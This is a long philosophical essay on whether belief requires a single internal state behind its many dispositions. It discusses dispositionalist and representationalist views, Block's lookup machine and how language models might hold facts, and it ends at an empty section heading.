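# Whether belief requires a single internal cause behind its dispositions

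## The question and four possible answers

In the philosophy of mind, belief is the attitude a person has toward whatever they take to be true. The word does not imply faith or hesitation in this use, so people believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk. A person can also believe something without thinking about it, as someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one passenger may believe that the train will be late while another doubts it or hopes for it.

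A person who believes that Paris is the capital of France will say so, act on it, reason from it and be surprised to be told otherwise. The question is whether a single internal state must cause all these different responses for the person, or a machine that responds the same way, to count as believing it. Philosophers have disagreed about this since at least the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers have recently run experiments to look for such a state inside language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

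### Dispositions and what lies beneath them

A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass would shatter if struck, and it is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The blow is the stimulus of the disposition, and the shattering is its manifestation.

Other things can prevent a disposition from manifesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a glass packed so carefully that it would survive a blow. Many philosophers hold that the glass is still fragile and that the packing only masks its fragility, though some dispute this. Beliefs can also be masked, as when a Muscovite in 1937 thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet.

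The glass is fragile because of something about it, presumably its molecular structure. A non-dispositional state that gives a thing its disposition is called the disposition's categorical basis. Two equally fragile glasses can have different bases for their fragility, such as an irregular atomic structure in one and weak bonds between molecules in the other. Metaphysicians still disagree about whether every disposition needs a basis. An electron's charge looks like a disposition, but the electron has no known parts that could explain it. The dispute matters less for glasses, brains and computers, since they plainly have inner structure.

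Fragility also has more than one stimulus. The same vase may break when someone strikes it and when someone twists it, and the explanations may differ. Its material might be brittle throughout, which would explain the first break, and a hairline crack at the neck might explain the second. Most people would call the vase fragile without asking whether both breaks have the same explanation. The possibility that matters for belief is that a single object can have different bases for its dispositions. The claim that two believers might differ from each other internally is separate and much less contentious.

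A representation is an internal state with content, meaning that it stands for things being a certain way and so can be accurate or inaccurate. The molecular structure of a glass is a basis for its fragility but has no content, whereas a diary entry that reads "Paris is the capital of France" does. Representationalists think that believing involves having something relevantly like the diary entry in one's head. They think it must also play the right role there, since a person can represent the same proposition while merely imagining it. Philosophers sometimes describe this difference with the metaphor of a "belief box" in which the mind keeps what it takes to be true.

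### One belief, six dispositions

Suppose that a traveller believes that Paris is the capital of France. Among much else, the traveller is disposed to do the following:

- state it, when someone asks what the capital of France is;
- complete the sentence "The capital of France is ..." with "Paris";
- pick Paris from a list that also contains Lyon, Marseille and Nice;
- reject a false rival, such as the claim that Lyon is the capital;
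- use it in a two-step inference, for instance in working out which city is the capital of the country where Bordeaux lies;
- book the train to Paris when a meeting is to take place in the French capital.

All of this holds only if other things are equal. A traveller who wants to mislead will say "Lyon", and one who hates trains will fly. The list is also far from complete, and many philosophers would add private reactions, such as feeling surprised at evidence that the capital has moved.

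In an ordinary adult, the six dispositions occur together so reliably that it is natural to suppose they have a single cause. But for less familiar facts, a person may have some of them without the others. Many people could pick Canberra from a list of Australian cities as the capital but could not name it unaided. Do they believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia? The question may not have a yes-or-no answer, and the theories differ over what would settle it.

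### Four demands

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) considers whether artificial systems can have beliefs, and arranges theories of belief by how much they require of a believer's internal structure. Dispositionalism requires the least and representationalism the most. It helps here to divide that range into four demands, each adding to the one before.

The weakest demand is only that the traveller have the dispositions. Gilbert Ryle held this view, called dispositionalism, in the 1940s. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel holds a broader form that includes conscious experience. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, explain the idea by comparing belief to personality. On this view, no single mental state need make a person a believer, just as none need make a person extraverted.

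A somewhat stronger demand is that each disposition have an internal basis, though not necessarily the same one. David Armstrong's account of dispositions leads to a demand of this kind. Schwitzgebel imagines a figure of solid, undifferentiated balsa wood that somehow always acts exactly as a believer would. Such a figure is surely physically impossible, but one can describe it without contradiction. It believes if belief requires only outward behaviour, but not if belief requires something inside that is responsible for the behaviour. A traveller with six separate mechanisms for the six dispositions easily meets the stronger demand.

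That traveller does not count as having the belief if belief requires a shared basis. There would have to be one thing that explains why the traveller states the fact, recognises it in a list and books the train, and removing it would disturb all six dispositions. Martin Davies makes a similar demand, but about inferences that fit a common pattern rather than the several effects of one belief. A shared basis need not represent anything or be separate from the bases of other beliefs. A single network of connections might underlie what the traveller thinks about Paris, Rome and the price of coffee.

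The strongest demand rules out the tangle. It requires a separate state whose content is that Paris is the capital of France, and which causes the traveller's behaviour by virtue of being that state. Jerry Fodor is the best-known defender of such states. If beliefs are like this, a person should be able, at least in principle, to gain or lose the belief about Paris without changing the one about Rome.

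The strongest demand combines two ideas, that the basis carries content and that there is only one of it, and a theorist can accept the first without the second. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe models of memory on which a person stores beliefs in separate fragments and may keep several redundant copies of the same belief, each with its own connections to other thoughts. A traveller with such a memory might have several representations that Paris is the capital. So a good argument that beliefs are representations does not by itself show that each belief is a single state.

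### Three things "unified" can mean

Much of the trouble in this area comes from the word "unified", which people apply to three different arrangements.

In single-state unity, one internal state underlies all the dispositions that go with a given belief, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. Databases offer a clear model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) points out that in a well-designed database, every query about a given fact draws on "a single source of truth", whatever form the query takes.

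Shared-part unity concerns something that many beliefs have in common. A person's grasp of the concept of France might contribute to the belief that Paris is its capital, the belief that it borders Spain, and inferences about French wine. Knowledge of a rule can play a similar role. The usual evidence for common elements is that people who can think one thought can normally think related ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi.

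A shared truth marker is an internal feature that marks any claim the system takes to be true, on any subject. It would be present for claims the system accepts about the capital of France, the boiling point of water or the result of last night's match, and absent for claims it takes to be false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for roughly this kind of uniformity across domains before calling a representation in a language model belief-like.

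None of the three implies either of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary organism that enters one state, alpha, when P is true and another, beta, when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have no structure in common. If every belief were like this, each could be a single state with a full set of effects, yet beliefs would share no parts. Conversely, a traveller might have one representation of France that feeds six separate mechanisms, each with its own record of the capital. The truth marker could be active for "Paris is the capital of France" whether the system retrieved the fact from one place or six.

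An argument for one kind of unity is therefore not an argument for another. People can recombine the parts of their thoughts, which is a reason to believe that thoughts share parts, but it doesn't settle whether the traveller's six dispositions have one source. Likewise, finding a general marker of truth in an experiment does not show where a system stores the fact about Paris.

### What belief consists in and what shows it

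Red spots are good evidence of measles, but the disease itself is a viral infection, which a patient could have before any spots appear. Extraversion seems different. Someone who seeks out company, talks readily to strangers and enjoys doing so needs nothing more to be an extravert.

Everyone in the debate agrees that the traveller's answers and bookings are evidence of belief. They disagree over whether the disposition to produce them is the belief, as a disposition to be sociable is extraversion, or only an outward sign of it, as a rash is a sign of measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good test case in Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Until someone looks inside Rudolfo, all parties have the same reasons to say that he believes what his colleagues believe about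 tax deadlines. If they then look and find nothing resembling a representation, a dispositionalist will say that he believes it anyway, while a representationalist will say that the evidence was misleading.

Even a perfect correlation between the dispositions and a brain state could not settle what belief is. Schwitzgebel is explicit that the dispositionalist thesis is about what constitutes belief, and that two things may vary together without one constituting the other. If neuroscientists discovered that every human being with the six dispositions also had a single brain state behind them, that state might be the belief, or it might be what happens to produce the belief in humans. A dispositionalist could still use the discovery, since finding the state in someone who refuses to talk would be a good reason to expect them to board the right train.

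### Language models

A language model is an artificial neural network that learns from data to continue a text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains the process more fully. In outline, the model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each performing arithmetic on the previous layer's results. The final layer yields a probability for every possible next token; the system appends a likely one and starts again. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine this arithmetic, chiefly the weights on the network's connections. In training, an algorithm adjusts them gradually, often over trillions of words, to improve the predictions. Further training on example conversations turns the model into a chatbot. Activations are the numbers the network computes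 between a particular input and its output. Parameters ordinarily stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for each input. So if a model has a standing belief about Paris, one it keeps even when nobody is asking about it, we should look for that belief in the parameters, and it would show up in the activations when the model uses it.

Most of the traveller's dispositions carry over to such a system. Elhelo and colleagues' tests include completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list, judging a statement true or false, and answering two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis?" A model with access to booking software can also book a train. In 2025, Schwitzgebel judged the models of the time too inconsistent to meet a dispositional standard in general, but granted that they were already very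 stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

Good answers are only defeasible evidence of the underlying ability, as Millière and Buckner stress, because a model may succeed through some shallow regularity in the test. Evidence from inside the model has a corresponding weakness. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a probe for truth, which is trained on the activations for sentences that people have labelled true or false and must then classify sentences by itself. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but only an intervention on them can show whether the model relies on it.

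A model can also have some of the dispositions that normally go with a belief and lack others, depending partly on how it learned the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching new facts to models of the Qwen3 family. Some models trained repeatedly on the same statement, while others trained on varied restatements, questions and implications. After repetition alone, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking, compared with 3 to 4 points lower after varied training. The gap appeared on questions that required a model to apply the fact, combine it with others or reason about a counterfactual. A model can evidently learn to recite a sentence without gaining the other dispositions that normally go with believing it, which is a problem for any view that credits the model with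 the belief because it can recite the sentence.

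## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that the traveller needs only the right dispositions to have the belief. They hold this view for different reasons, some of which allow a larger role for inner causes than others.

### Ryle's many tracks

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that intelligent behaviour is the outward effect of hidden operations in the mind. He proposed that much of our talk about minds is really talk about dispositions, and pointed out that a single disposition can show itself in many ways. Philosophers call such dispositions many-track. A hard object, for example, resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. People's traits show themselves in even more varied ways. Jane Austen had to show what Elizabeth Bennet did, said, thought and felt in many situations to convey her particular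 kind of pride.

Ryle also thought that belief was many-track. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, quotes Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater says so, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it, but is also "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Schwitzgebel points out that shuddering and imagining disasters fit badly with the usual textbook description of Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who reduces the mind to outward behaviour.

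Ryle denied that the belief is a further thing that causes the shuddering and the warnings. In a line that Ned Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he wrote that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". We can explain why a glass broke by naming a cause, such as a stone hitting it, or by saying what sort of glass it was, such as brittle. For Ryle, "because he believes the ice is thin" is the second kind of explanation. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point against Krzysztof Posłajko, who thinks that ordinary people conceive of beliefs as hidden causes. People say that a curve steepens because its equation is exponential, without thinking that the equation pushes the curve upward.

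This leaves open whether something inside the skater causes all the reactions. A materials scientist can ask what makes the glass brittle, and a psychologist can ask what underlies the belief. Ryle argued against one kind of inner cause. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent planning, the planning would need planning too, and nobody could ever begin. But this regress concerns only mental acts that come before behaviour, so a stored state that guides the skater without deliberation would not start it.

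### Belief and desire together

The best-known difficulty for Ryle's approach is that a belief by itself leads to no particular behaviour. Schwitzgebel takes an example from Roderick Chisholm, who raised the problem in 1957. A man may believe that his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes, but he is disposed to go to the station only if he wants to meet her and has roughly correct beliefs about how to get there. Any list of his dispositions must therefore mention his other beliefs and his desires, which makes the account circular if it aims to explain all mental states in terms of behaviour.

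Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), responded by defining belief and desire together:

- Someone desires that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true.
- Someone believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true.

Suppose that the traveller wants to attend a meeting in the French capital. Taking the Paris train would satisfy that desire in a world where Paris is the capital. The formula also covers the traveller who wants to mislead a questioner and answers "Lyon", since this deceives the questioner only if Lyon is not the capital. The false answer is therefore an effect of the belief that Paris is the capital, even though it looked like an exception to it.

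The same behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and desires. Someone who boards the Paris train might think that the capital is Lyon and want to miss the meeting. Stalnaker recognised this problem and added a condition about where beliefs come from. Roughly, a belief that P is a state that, in good conditions, a person would be in only because P is the case. This condition concerns what causes the belief. It helps to determine what the belief is about, but does not restrict how many mechanisms produce the resulting behaviour.

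Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, describes another way out of the circle, though he rejects behaviourism on other grounds. The method comes from Frank Ramsey and David Lewis, and it replaces each mental word with a variable. For the traveller, a very small part of the result might look like this:

The traveller is in a state that reading a reliable atlas tends to cause. Together with a second state, it tends to cause the booking of a Paris train.

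Here ∃ means "there is", x₁ stands for the belief about Paris and x₂ for the desire to attend the meeting. The full formula would have a variable for every mental state and describe all their connections without using any mental words. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, already use this method. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use it too if they let the variables stand for the causal bases of dispositions.

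The formula has one variable per belief, but it requires one internal state per belief only if a variable such as x₁ must stand for a single, natural state. If x₁ can be any property, it could be the property of having six separate mechanisms that are all set to Paris, and a traveller built that way would satisfy the formula. The problem of circularity gives no reason to restrict x₁ so as to rule this traveller out.

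The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus's version is further from the idea of an inner sentence. She proposed that someone believes a state of affairs obtains if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it did. So a thirsty man and his thirsty dog who both run toward a mirage can share a belief, although the dog has no words for it. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, defends her claim that what we believe is, in an important sense, not the sort of thing that is true or false, but he does not endorse her arguments that nobody can believe something impossible. If Marcus is right that beliefs relate us to states of affairs, our using sentences to report beliefs is no reason to expect a sentence in the believer's head.

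### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Schwitzgebel explains belief using what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a belief. In his stock example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes behavioural dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer; phenomenal dispositions (dispositions to have conscious experiences), such as feeling surprise at finding no beer; and cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype well enough in the respects that matter in the context. Schwitzgebel can freely mention desires and other beliefs when describing these dispositions because he does not try to reduce the mental to anything else.

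No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief, and some departures from the stereotype are excused, as when Joe keeps quiet about his beer because a gunman has ordered him to. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates excused departures from those that count against belief. Roughly, a departure is excused if it gives no reason to expect Joe to depart from the stereotype elsewhere.

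Schwitzgebel accepts that the stereotype would be of little use if its dispositions did not usually occur together. A single underlying state could explain why they do, but he also mentions another explanation, that people expect one another to be coherent. Someone who says there is beer in the fridge and then walks to the shop for some will have to explain themselves, and people who reason properly tend to bring their dispositions into line. This may be only part of the explanation, since people don't need social pressure to both name Paris and pick it from a list. Still, it shows that dispositions can occur together without one state producing them all.

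### When is a pattern real?

Some philosophers object that a mere pattern of dispositions is too insubstantial to be a belief. Daniel Dennett gave the standard reply in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that a pattern really exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

He illustrated this with grids of black and white dots. Suppose a grid has 900 dots in vertical stripes, with some dots flipped to the wrong colour. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, it is shorter to state the rule for the stripes and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate each exception, so the list takes 90 bits, and the rule adds little. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions this way takes more bits than listing the whole grid. But an ideal code would still need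 only about 730 bits, so the stripes are still a real pattern, though a faint one. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, the stripes are gone and no code saves anything on average.

Attributing a belief saves effort in a similar way. "She believes that Paris is the capital of France" replaces an open-ended list of statements about what she would say, choose, infer or book in various circumstances. The pattern will have exceptions, as the stripes do. Dennett thought this saving was enough to make beliefs real, whether or not each one corresponds to a separate inner item.

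By this test, the stripes are equally real whether one person printed them with a stencil or nine people each painted one. But if nine painters all produced stripes of the same width, it probably wasn't luck. They may have received the same instructions. Likewise, if six mechanisms in the traveller's head all favour Paris, the same geography lesson may have set all of them. So a strong pattern is good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be a past event rather than a state the traveller is in now.

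### Aliens who act like believers

Schwitzgebel's best-known argument concerns aliens. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he describes Alpha-1, an alien of unknown construction that has all the dispositions of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. He holds that these dispositions are enough for Alpha-1 to believe it, whatever is going on inside it.

In a more recent example, Schwitzgebel imagines a creature whose architecture is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on the human internet and recoils in horror. It would not buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most of us would naturally say the creature believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He then reverses the example, imagining someone whose architecture is as close to ours as possible but who has no tendency to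 avoid or criticise the dungarees or to feel anything about them. This person does not seem to have the belief.

Schwitzgebel also gives a practical argument. Suppose we reserved "belief" for creatures built like us and said that others merely "schmelieve" things. If Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan schmelieves it, both will be unhappy to get a pair as a birthday present. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, and we would use it for every new acquaintance, since we rarely know how people work inside. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word, or should be.

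The examples make a good case against requiring a human architecture, but a much weaker case that internal organisation is irrelevant. I can tell that a stranger's watch keeps time without knowing whether it contains a spring or a quartz crystal, but it must contain something that keeps time. Similarly, a creature with an architecture very different from ours might still have a single state, of some unfamiliar kind, behind all its reactions to the dungarees. To test whether belief requires a single state, we would need an example in which the recoil, the refusal to buy and the low opinion of wearers each have a separate source. I doubt that many people would stop attributing the belief on learning this, but the intuition is weaker than the one about Alpha-1, and the published examples do not test it.

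The practical argument could also weaken. In the discussion beneath his 2022 post, Schwitzgebel concedes that if a detailed representational account of the mind were entirely correct, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use "belief" for the states it describes. He separately sets out his doubts that any such account is correct in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023).

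### People who half believe

Another argument for dispositionalism comes from people who seem neither to believe something nor to fail to believe it. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this to her friends and husband, but she is afraid when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods she admits it to her therapist. When she is at work and not thinking about him, it is hard to say whether she believes he smokes. Saying that she is 60 per cent confident doesn't describe her, since she is quite sure that he smokes in some situations and quite sure that he doesn't in others. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all of her dispositions, there is nothing further to find out. If a belief were a stored item, there would have to be a hidden fact about whether the item was there.

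Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that representationalists can explain such cases, and in more detail. They distinguish several kinds:

- Someone who can no longer recall an old friend's name, but can pick out "Konstantin" from a list, still has the name in storage and has trouble gaining access to it.
- Antonio feels sure of a higher power in church and will not defend the idea in debate. He has two conflicting beliefs, and the setting determines which one is active.
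- Ben reads that a bridge on his route to work is closed, tells his wife, and drives toward it the next morning anyway. Either an older belief or a habit is steering him while the new belief lies idle.

They also deny that representationalists must give a yes-or-no answer about whether the person has the belief. A representation may influence only some of a person's thought and behaviour, and it can be vague how much influence it needs for the person to count as a believer.

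This reply seems right but limited. Half-belief does not refute representationalism, and it is useful to know whether Ben forgot about the bridge or was on autopilot. But in these explanations, either a representation fails to have its usual effects or a second state produces some of the behaviour. If such failures are common, storing a representation does not guarantee having the full set of dispositions. A dispositionalist can also accept all of these explanations of why someone's dispositions are mixed.

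Moore and Botterill's more serious objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype. Examples like beer in the fridge work because most people who want a beer do much the same thing. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep or leap out of bed, depending on what they want and where they are. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena seems to dispose people to do nothing except say so when asked. Defining a belief by its usual effects, they suggest, is like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on foot, by car and with a limp. In their view, the content of the belief comes first, and its effects depend on what else is in the person's mind.

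Schwitzgebel has a partial answer, because he does not require a finite list of dispositions. Ordinary speakers can work out new ones as needed. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor, and that disposition is part of the belief too. But the reason speakers can work this out is surely that they know what the belief is about and can combine it with the person's aims. Stalnaker's formula already combines the two, so it needs no stereotype for the belief about Napoleon. It covers anything a person might do that would satisfy their desires if Napoleon had died on St Helena. The objection is therefore much stronger against stereotypes than against dispositionalism in general. It also does not show that the content belongs to a single state, since six mechanisms could all carry the same information about Paris.

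### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, Block designed an example of a system that has all the right dispositions, but for a reason that seems suspect. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, consists in a capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block's machine holds an hour-long typed conversation. Beforehand, a large team of programmers has listed everything a person might type first and written one sensible reply to each. For each reply, they have listed everything the person might type next and written replies to that, and so on until they have an enormous branching tree that covers the full hour. During the conversation, the machine finds the branch that matches what the person has typed so far and prints the reply stored there. It can discuss Paris, jokes or grief as well as its programmers can. But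 Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it shows is the programmers'.

Block supposes that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of twenty words, a figure he calls arbitrary. The programmers' tree then needs 10¹⁵ replies to the person's first sentence. It needs 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰ replies to the second, because each possible pair of sentences has its own reply, and 10¹⁵ⁿ replies to the *n*th. At the sixth sentence it needs 10⁹⁰ replies, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The person might type fifty sentences in an hour, which would require 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Block's own figure is 10¹⁵⁰⁰, because he counts lists of a hundred sentences in which the machine's fifty vary as well as the person's.

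Even this is an underestimate, because the machine must also be able to respond to nonsense. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) lets the person type up to 500 characters at a time. With about a hundred characters on the keyboard, that allows about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages in the first turn alone.

Christopher Peacocke described a related case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A body on Earth looks human from the outside but has no brain. It sends what its sense organs register to a computer on Mars, which stores a vast set of instructions for what a typical human would do after any given history and stimulation. The computer controls the body by radio. Although the body books trains to Paris and corrects people who say that Lyon is the capital of France, Peacocke held that it has no beliefs.

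### From the machine to a causal requirement

Applied to the traveller's belief, the argument from these cases runs roughly as follows:

1. A lookup machine or a remote-controlled body could have all the dispositions that go with believing that Paris is the capital of France.
2. It would not believe this.
3. So having the dispositions is not enough for belief.
4. The machine differs from a real believer only in what produces its dispositions.
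5. So whether a system believes something depends partly on what produces its dispositions.

Defenders of single-state unity must add that the dispositions are produced in the right way only if one internal state produces them. Critics have mostly attacked the earlier steps of the argument.

One reply is that the machine could not exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber works out how long such a machine could sustain a conversation within the limits of physics. His *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) summarises the result as no more than a few seconds. Block anticipated this kind of reply, and argues that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute an account of what intelligence is. He also suggests shrinking the machine by restricting the conversation to a small vocabulary, but that would not help much. Even with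 only a thousand possible remarks per turn, 27 turns give 10⁸¹ conversations.

Shieber's result is a strong defence of the dispositionalist claim that good conversation is reliable evidence of thought, because anything that converses well for an hour is not using a table of this kind. The result doesn't help dispositionalists defend a claim about what belief consists in. Schwitzgebel can't appeal to it, since his own balsa-wood figure is also physically impossible.

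Another reply is that the machine's dispositions are narrower than they look, since it can only type and its tree runs out after an hour. Block answers that programmers could in principle catalogue a robot's sensory inputs too, since these can also be divided into a finite number of distinguishable patterns. They could also make the tree long enough for a human lifetime, and no human can converse for longer than that. If a critic objects that people *would* go on indefinitely if their memories were unlimited and they never tired or died, the critic has started to describe the mechanisms inside people, which a behaviourist had hoped to avoid.

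In Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, the stereotype for a belief includes conscious experiences, and nothing in Block's description suggests that the machine has any. By this standard, the machine is at best an in-between case, though it might have what Schwitzgebel calls belief*, which is belief without the requirement of consciousness. The machine as described is therefore not a counterexample to his account. But suppose that it also feels surprise and inner conviction at all the right moments, each produced by its own entry in the table. Schwitzgebel would then have to say that it believes, because it fits the whole stereotype, and it is far from clear that he would be wrong.

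A dispositionalist can also deny that the remote-controlled body really has the dispositions. Schlosser discusses a sorcerer who would make a paper cup fragile whenever someone was about to strike it. The cup would break if struck, but it is not fragile, and philosophers call this mimicking a disposition. The computer on Mars may likewise be mimicking dispositions that the body lacks. This seems a fair description, but it relies on the fact that the cup has no basis of its own for breaking. A dispositionalist who gives this reply has therefore accepted that something about the believer must be responsible for the dispositions.

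McDermott takes the boldest position, that the machine may well think. Suppose scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by computing some of its results in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could do this to the mind program repeatedly until it had stored every possible reply, and the result would be Block's table. No programmer would have composed any of the replies. If the original program had thoughts, why would making it faster remove them? McDermott concludes only that nobody can dismiss the possibility without argument.

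His argument is hard to assess, since the procedure guarantees the same replies and the dispute is over whether the same replies are enough. But it does make Block's verdict less obvious, because storing one or two results surely leaves the program's beliefs intact, and it is hard to say at which step they would disappear. It is also harder to deny that the program has beliefs than to deny that it is intelligent. Looking up an answer is a poor substitute for working it out, but someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France normally does just remember it.

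### Bad causes and single causes

Even if the replies fail and neither system believes anything, the conclusion is modest, as Block points out. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His thesis rules out at least one kind of process as a source of intelligent behaviour, but allows any number of others. He also doubts that the processes it rules out have anything interesting in common. Another of his examples is a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. Although that computer does a great deal of processing, he is still inclined to say that it does not think.

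Block's diagnosis of the lookup machine is that its processing is too elementary, not that its replies lack a common cause. He admits that he cannot say much about what richer processing would involve. The machine does lack a single record of the fact about Paris. Its replies on the subject are stored in separate entries, and someone could delete one without affecting the rest. This may well contribute to the impression that it believes nothing. But the machine also has no perception and never works anything out, so we cannot tell from the example which of these defects is responsible.

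In another sense, the machine already has a common cause for everything it does. At any moment, its place in the tree fixes all the replies it would give from then on, whatever the subject. The body on Earth has one too, since a single computer on Mars controls all of its movements. Having a common cause doesn't seem to make either of them more of a believer. A defender of single-state unity will say that these are the wrong sort of single cause, because each underlies all the supposed beliefs at once, not just the one about Paris. That reply is reasonable, but it needs its own argument.

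A fairer test would be a traveller with six rich mechanisms, one for each disposition. All six learn from what the traveller sees and hears, and would change if a reliable source reported that the French government had moved to Lyon. The objections to the lookup machine and the remote-controlled body do not apply, because this traveller does not look up prepared replies and is not controlled by anyone on Mars. Yet no single internal state lies behind the belief.

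## Armstrong's demand for an internal basis

A traveller with six separate mechanisms has every disposition that Ryle requires for belief. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong agreed with Ryle that the concept of a belief is the concept of a disposition, but thought Ryle had misunderstood what having a disposition involves. He held that something in the believer must be responsible for the dispositions, even when the believer is asleep.

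### The glass that nobody strikes

Ryle denied that we report any state of a glass, observed or hidden, when we call it brittle. Tim Crane's *Introduction* (1995) to a book-length debate between Armstrong and two other philosophers explains what Armstrong found wrong with this. He relied on the Truthmaker Principle, which he took from C. B. Martin: if a statement is true, something must make it true. With that principle, the argument goes roughly as follows:

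1. A glass can be brittle now even if nobody ever strikes it.
2. If it is true that the glass is brittle, something makes it true.
3. No actual breaking makes it true, because the glass never breaks.
4. A breaking that would have happened in other circumstances can't make it true either, because there is no such event.
5. So something about the glass as it actually is makes it true.
6. This must be a non-dispositional state, such as the arrangement of its molecules. If it were only another disposition, the same question would arise again.

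The argument also applies to belief. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), Armstrong points out that we can say a man in dreamless sleep believes the earth is round. The man is not saying, doing or experiencing anything that could make this true, so something else about him must make it true while he sleeps.

Comparing two cases makes the argument harder to resist. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, quotes a version of this comparison from Stephen Mumford, whose account of dispositions Owens goes on to reject. If two objects receive exactly the same blow and only one breaks, they must have differed in some way. Likewise, if one sleeping traveller would answer "Paris" on waking and another would answer "Lyon", they presumably differ already.

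A statement about what would happen can be true of an object that lacks the corresponding disposition, as with the sorcerer's paper cup. This suggests that it isn't enough for a follower of Ryle to say that the two differ only in what they would do.

Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, found a different gap in Ryle's position. Even if "he believes that his boss is coming to dinner" means only that he would do various things in various circumstances, such as buying Scotch if he has none and knows that his boss likes it, there may be more to the state he is in. When we call arsenic a poison, we say only what it does to people who swallow it, but arsenic is also a particular chemical element.

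### Dispositions with nothing underneath

Alston thought Armstrong had gone too far in the other direction. Armstrong claimed that having a disposition "entails that the object is in some non-dispositional state", so that a disposition without a basis would be a contradiction. Alston replied that a particle with no internal structure, which an electron may be, would still react to things in characteristic ways.

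McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses a thought experiment to defend the possibility of a disposition with no basis. Suppose we had a nearly complete list of an object's properties and their effects. The object always reacts in a certain way in certain circumstances, but nothing else on the list explains why. McKitrick thinks it would be more natural to say that the object has an inexplicable disposition than that it has none. Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, defends the opposing claim that any physical object with a disposition must have it in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic.

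If Alston and McKitrick are right, step 6 is not a necessary truth. This matters for Schwitzgebel's balsa-wood figure, but hardly for people or language models. Alston accepts that anything with an internal structure owes its dispositions to that structure, so Armstrong can hold that real candidates for belief have an internal basis for their dispositions without claiming that the concept of a disposition guarantees one.

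### The belief as a brain state

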